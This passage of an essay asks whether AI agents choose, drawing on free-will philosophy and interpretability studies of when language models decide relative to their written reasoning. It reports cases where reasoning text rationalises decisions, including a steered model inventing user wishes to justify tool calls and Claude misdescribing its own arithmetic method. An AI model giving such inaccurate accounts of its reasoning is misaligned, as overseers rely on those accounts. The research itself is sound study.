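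Another worry in the critique is that developers will escape blame by saying the system decided. They may try, but a company can be responsible for what its employees choose to do, and List already holds that free will is not enough for responsibility.

### Acting only when prompted

The shopping agent did nothing until the woman typed her request, and someone might object that it therefore doesn't choose. List answers this kind of objection by comparing such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He claims only that a system can have free will while it is making choices. He also imagines a drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody specified in advance. He thinks the capacity to take initiative comes in degrees.

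Comparing an AI system to a hibernating animal overstates the system's independence, since the animal wakes up by itself. But someone can be prompted and still choose. When a waiter asks the woman whether she wants tea or coffee, she still makes the decision herself, even though she makes it only because he asked.

How much the prompt leaves open matters more, and that has changed quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, a model from 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

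METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, and it described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. The hours refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent runs, and the agent fails half the tasks of that length. Even so, one instruction can now start work in which the agent has to decide what to try first, when to abandon an approach and whether the result is good enough, because the instruction settles few of these things.

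METR supplies every task, however, so its measurements don't show whether an agent would find something to do unprompted. The woman's brain is active all night whether or not anyone speaks to her, while a model computes nothing until it is run, and a program that runs it every hour only replaces the woman's prompt with a timer. Agents' ability to complete long tasks therefore weakens the objection to saying that they choose, but it is much weaker evidence that they act on their own initiative.

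### When do people call a robot free?

Many people would say that the agent isn't free because it doesn't feel anything. *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* (Shepherd, 2014) tested how much consciousness matters to such judgements. In one experiment, 166 adults read about Jim, who had no conscious vision on his right side, although his brain still processed what was there. Jim punched a man who stood on his left in some versions of the story and on his right in others. On a scale from 1 to 6, average agreement that Jim did it of his own free will was above 5 when he consciously saw the man and about 4.2 when he did not. Whether the punch was in character for Jim made no significant difference. The result is slightly harder to interpret because 40 of the 99 people who read the unconscious version thought Jim was aware of punching the man.

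Shepherd also described robots that look, talk and act exactly like people. One of them, Sal, finds a wallet and either steals or returns it. Participants tended to call Sal free and responsible if told that the robots were conscious, and tended not to if told that the robots felt nothing.

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, asked which part of consciousness matters when people judge whether robots have free will. In their first study, with 324 students, it did not matter whether the robots had learned their behaviour or been programmed with it. In the second, 278 students read about robots that either had conscious experiences or only appeared to. The students rated the conscious robots about a third of a point higher for free will on a seven-point scale, a difference that was only just statistically significant. They did not rate them significantly higher for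 moral responsibility or for the ability to reason.

The students' beliefs about whether the robots had emotions statistically accounted for the whole difference in how much free will they thought the robots had. Beliefs about sensations, such as smelling food, explained nothing further. Nahmias and his colleagues suggest that a free agent has to be able to care about what happens, and that caring involves feeling.

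*The Pragmatist Approach* cites this research to support its claim that a system without guilt or pride cannot be responsible. Nahmias and colleagues provide weak support for that claim, since their students held both kinds of robot about equally responsible. The studies also don't show whether people think robots choose, because the free-will score combined eight statements, only one of which was about being able to make choices. Someone could think that a robot without feelings chooses which cereal to buy and still give it a low free-will score.

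### What each account implies for the shopping agent

| Account | Does the agent choose? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing represented options (McCarthy, Drescher) | Yes, if it really compared the drinks | Whether its representation of the drinks determined the order |
| The best explanation treats it as an agent (List, Martela) | Martela would probably say yes, and List leaves current systems open | Whether a mechanical explanation would do as well |
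| Commitment (Frankfurt, Bratman, Keshet) | Perhaps, but without the commitment of a person; Keshet says no | Whether it has lasting policies about which goals to act on |
| Real openness or a new power (Kane, Steward, O'Connor) | There is no good reason to think it does so freely, and for Steward no reason to think it acts | Whether the agent itself settles something that was open, which a random draw does not show |
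| Self-maintenance (Barandiaran and Almendros) | Not as an autonomous agent | Whether it keeps itself in existence and has goals of its own |
| A conscious whole (Tononi and colleagues) | No, on ordinary hardware | The physical structure of its chips |
| Caring (Nahmias and colleagues) | Perhaps, but not freely | Whether it feels anything |

Nobody currently has a reliable test for whether a machine feels anything, and no experiment on the agent would show that it has O'Connor's power. It is easier to investigate whether the agent compared the drinks. It wrote that decaffeinated coffee contains a little caffeine and then ordered rooibos. If it would have ordered rooibos whatever it had written, because the shop listed rooibos first, then the written comparison did not determine what it ordered.

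## Does a language model's stated reasoning produce its choice?

The shopping agent's sentence about caffeine looks like the reason for its order, but the model might have written the sentence to fit an order it was going to place anyway. Developers call the text a model writes before its answer or action its reasoning text, or chain of thought.

People have raised the same worry about human choices. An epiphenomenalist thinks that the woman's feeling of being torn accompanies her decision without affecting it, and Libet's experiments made some people suspect that conscious deciding comes too late to affect the choice. In each case, someone can observe the deliberation, but a hidden process might produce the decision by itself.

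But reasoning text, such as the sentence about caffeine, differs from a feeling because it becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next. Reasoning text is also poor evidence of experience, because a model trained on human writing would produce phrases like "let me think about this" whether or not it felt anything.

A model's stated reasoning can have a large effect on its choice. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images into commands for cars and robots. When they replaced a model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning but kept the images the same, its navigation score fell from 72.14 to 11.84 per cent. They also trained models to give the command before the explanation, so that the explanation could not affect the command. These models performed better.

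Lin and colleagues' first experiment shows that a model can follow reasoning that someone else gives it. When the model writes its own reasoning, it might still decide first and then write reasoning that fits the decision.

### Decisions that are readable before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such early decisions in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two small models that anyone can download and examine internally. The researchers gave the models requests along with lists of software tools, such as a weather service. For each request, the model could call a tool or do something else, such as answer directly or explain that no tool would help.

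As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations after the model had read the request but before it had written any reasoning. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the model would call a tool.

The probe was evaluated by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen request that led to a tool call than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1. The AUROC was above 0.90 for each of the two models on each of the two sets of requests.

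To find out whether the signal affects the decision, the researchers averaged the activations for requests that led to a tool call (μ₊) and for requests that didn't (μ₋). The difference between the averages is a direction:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

They then added a multiple of it to the model's activations, h, as the model ran:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α away from it. The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped under the strongest push. Each percentage is based on 100 requests.

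| Model | Set of requests | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Esakkiraja and colleagues report that the share of decisions flipped ranged from 7 to 79 per cent overall. A push of similar size in an unrelated direction, which they took from a set of true-or-false puzzles, flipped no decisions.

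The reasoning text often justified the flip. In one case the request was to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool was a volume control. Without the push, Qwen3-4B reasoned that it couldn't play music and declined. With the push, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that the available function set the volume, and that it should therefore set the volume to 100. The researchers had two other language models classify the changes in the reasoning. The two models agreed on 58 of the tool calls that the push had added for Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and in 53 of these the reasoning contained an invented fact, value or user wish that supported the call.

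This resembles the case of the man who defended a choice of photograph he had never made, except that Qwen3-4B wrote its reasons before it acted rather than afterwards. The text may therefore have helped the push to produce the tool call. When the researchers switched off Qwen3-4B's reasoning, the strongest push added 29 per cent of tool calls on When2Call, compared with 62 per cent with reasoning on. This drop could mean that the reasoning contributed to the choice. It could also have occurred because the researchers kept applying the push while the model wrote, so a longer text gave the push more opportunities to act.

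For the same reason, the experiment can't show that the model's state before the reasoning determined the decision by itself. The push could have affected the decision partway through the reasoning.

### How often does the answer change along the way?

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a model write its reasoning, then cut the text off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. This method, which doesn't need a probe, gives a series of answers, starting with the one the model would have given without reasoning.

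Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32 per cent of cases. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average, or several hundred words, but this average varied widely between tasks. The figures below leave out changes that soon reversed.

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Cases in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 1% |
| Answering a multiple-choice question | 33% |
| Writing a search query | 37% |
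| Solving a mathematical problem with a numerical answer | 77% |

The other models that Datta and colleagues tested showed the same contrast between choosing tools and doing mathematics. A model can often match a request to a tool as soon as it has read both, but it usually has to work out a long calculation in writing. Most of the reasoning about tools therefore had no effect on the models' choices, while much of the reasoning about mathematics affected their answers.

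The title of their paper overstates what their method can show. Suppose someone interrupts the woman as she opens the cupboard and makes her name a drink. She says tea, and ten minutes later, after thinking it over, she has tea. We can learn from her early answer which way she was leaning, but she might have used those ten minutes to check whether she had any reason to change her mind.

A model's later text might be a check that rarely changes the answer but sometimes corrects a mistake. When Datta and colleagues used a probe to decide when to stop Qwen3-4B early, they saved about 500 tokens per question but lost up to 2 per cent in accuracy, so a small part of the omitted text was still affecting the answers.

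### The next word or the final answer?

Probes can also mislead because, just before a model writes "decaf", its activations must contain whatever is needed to produce that word. A probe might detect this and appear to have found a decision for decaf, even if the rest of the sentence explains why decaf won't do.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this by giving Qwen3.5-4B logic puzzles with several candidate answers and training two probes on the same activations. One probe had to identify the candidate the model was about to name, and the other its final answer. The researchers looked at the point just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet mentioned the right one.

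The first probe identified the coming word with an accuracy of 0.966. The second identified the final answer with an accuracy of 0.221, compared with 0.186 for guessing. The final answer was still unreadable sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but one token before, the accuracy was 0.857. That last figure reflects the word the model was about to write, so it isn't evidence that the model had already decided on its answer.

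A second experiment gave the opposite result. Han and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer multiple-choice questions on general subjects and compared each probe with always guessing the most common letter. The probe for the final answer beat this baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next letter beat it by only 23. The researchers could read the final answer even before the reasoning mentioned any of the options.

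The model, the task and the type of probe all differed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues don't know what reversed the order. They tried to vary the model and the task separately, but some of the probes failed to train. I suspect the task matters most, because Qwen3-8B could often have recalled the answer to a general question while reading it, whereas the puzzles needed several steps. That would fit Datta and colleagues' figures for tools and mathematics.

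In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found a decision that seems to form during the reasoning. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model wrote any reasoning, a probe of its activations predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations added little to what the text already showed. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976. When Mendi and Bent trained the same model to decide without reasoning, the decision was almost perfectly readable as soon as the model had read the conversation.

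Mendi and Bent point out that by the end the model has already written something like "the group has the wrong deadline, so I should correct it", and the probe's high figure there may just reflect that sentence.

Mendi and Bent therefore also tampered with the reasoning. Cutting it short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect evidently came from disrupting the format. When they kept the first half of the real reasoning instead of using filler throughout, the decisions moved back towards the original ones. They conclude that the content of the reasoning had a real but modest influence on the decisions.

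### What would count as having decided?

These experiments measure three different things, and people often call all of them "the decision".

A decision is decodable if a probe can predict it from the model's activations, even if those activations have no effect. *COMPASS* (2026) points out that subtracting one average from another always gives a direction, even for a component that contributes nothing to the output. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from models that do their intermediate reasoning in activations instead of words. A probe could identify which task the model was doing from those activations, but changing that information just before the model began to write had little effect on what it wrote.

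To show that a signal causes an outcome, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the outcome changes, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did. The result can depend on which outcome they measure. In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues took the activations from just before one wrong candidate's name and replaced them with activations from just before another's. The model named the second candidate next in 70 per cent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent when they changed nothing.

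A system has committed to a choice when it would no longer respond to a good reason to do something else. Esakkiraja and colleagues' early probe agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80 per cent of the time, so the early signal may have pointed to a different choice in a sizeable minority of cases. That looks more like a strong leaning than a commitment.

The experiments on human timing raise the same three issues. Fried's recordings might have detected only a leaning, and Schultze-Kraft's players could still cancel the movement after the early signal appeared.

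Researchers know exactly when a model wrote each word, so they don't have to rely on anyone's memory of a clock. They can also run the model again from the same state with one thing changed. But as far as anyone knows, the first word of the reasoning text doesn't mark the moment when the model becomes aware of anything, so finding that a decision came before the text doesn't show that it came before awareness.

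Even a decision made before the written reasoning follows some computation. Before a model writes its first word of reasoning, it processes the whole request through all of its layers, and it could compare its options then.

### Plans that do not appear in the text

There is some evidence that models consider options silently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit".

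The researchers found that the model already had representations of two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these and added a representation of "green", the model became likely to end the line differently. Making the same change at any other point in the line had no effect.

Here the early signal could be decoded, and changing it also changed the result. The model also represented two candidates and used one, which is at least a small part of choosing. It is less clear whether the model evaluated them against each other.

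Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they try. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues used a simpler method and found signs of planning in many other models. They could change a rhyme or the answer to a question by altering a model's activations beforehand.

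A model's account of its own methods can also be wrong. According to The Decoder, the same research found that Claude does arithmetic along two parallel paths, one estimating the result and the other working out the exact figure. When asked to explain its method, Claude described a different one. It presumably learned to explain arithmetic from people's writing and learned to do arithmetic separately, and nothing in its training required the two to match.

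### Can a model report its own states?

If a model can describe only what people usually do, we can learn little from its reasoning text about why it ordered rooibos. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested whether models can also report on their own internal states. He added the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The concept appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model could not identify it from the text.

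The strongest model named the right concept in about 20 per cent of Lindsey's trials. Macar and colleagues (2026) found a similar, modest ability in open models, which did not claim to notice a concept when nobody had added one. Models that had only learned to predict text lacked this ability, which appeared during later training.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) are more sceptical about what the models detect. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, they repeated the experiment on large open models. These models showed a limited kind of self-knowledge. They could often detect that something had happened but could not reliably identify what, and they tended to guess common, concrete things.

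In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations a model can put into words. For each word, they found the direction in the activations that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The direction for "soccer" was active just before the answer. When they replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

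These directions accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance in a typical concept's representation. Swapping that part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5 per cent. The researchers compare this arrangement to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once, including speech.

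So a model's report of what it has picked can depend on its representation of that thing. Such a report is better than a guess from the text, but it doesn't explain why the model made that choice. The man with the photograph knew which face he was holding and was still wrong about why he had chosen.

The method is also open to doubt. Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on words, so they expected some connection with verbal reports from the start. Their method mostly covers concepts that fit into a single token. They also acknowledge that the workspace in the brain depends on circulating signals, whereas the model passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. In a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, report that the Anthropic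 paper changed while they were discussing it with one of the researchers, partly in response to their questions.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which uses an open model to repeat a small part of their work, concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has experiences.

### From small models to the shopping agent

Most of the evidence about when models decide comes from small open models. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered decisions in models with about 4 and 9 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. Han and colleagues' main results come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and Mendi and Bent ran all their probe analyses only on Qwen3-8B. Datta and colleagues included a 30-billion-parameter model but warn that much larger ones may behave differently. Anthropic's researchers studied larger commercial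 models, but outsiders can't examine those models' activations to check the results.

Reasoning text could matter either less or more to a stronger model's choices. A stronger model might settle more questions while reading them, because more questions are easy for it, and its reasoning text would then matter less. But people also give stronger models longer tasks, in which much of the relevant information arrives partway through. The shopping agent may lean towards herbal tea as soon as it reads the woman's request, but it can't have settled on this brand of rooibos before searching the shop's website.

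Someone with access to the agent could test the order directly by stopping it just after the sentence about caffeine, changing the sentence to say that the rooibos contains caffeine and the coffee doesn't, and letting it continue. They could also reverse the shop's list of drinks, and run each version a hundred times.

If the agent usually bought the coffee after reading the altered sentence, what it writes about caffeine can affect what it orders. If it kept buying rooibos, the sentence had little influence, but the agent might still have compared the drinks in its activations, which is where Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" and "habit". The next step would be to find how the agent represents each drink's caffeine and change that representation instead.
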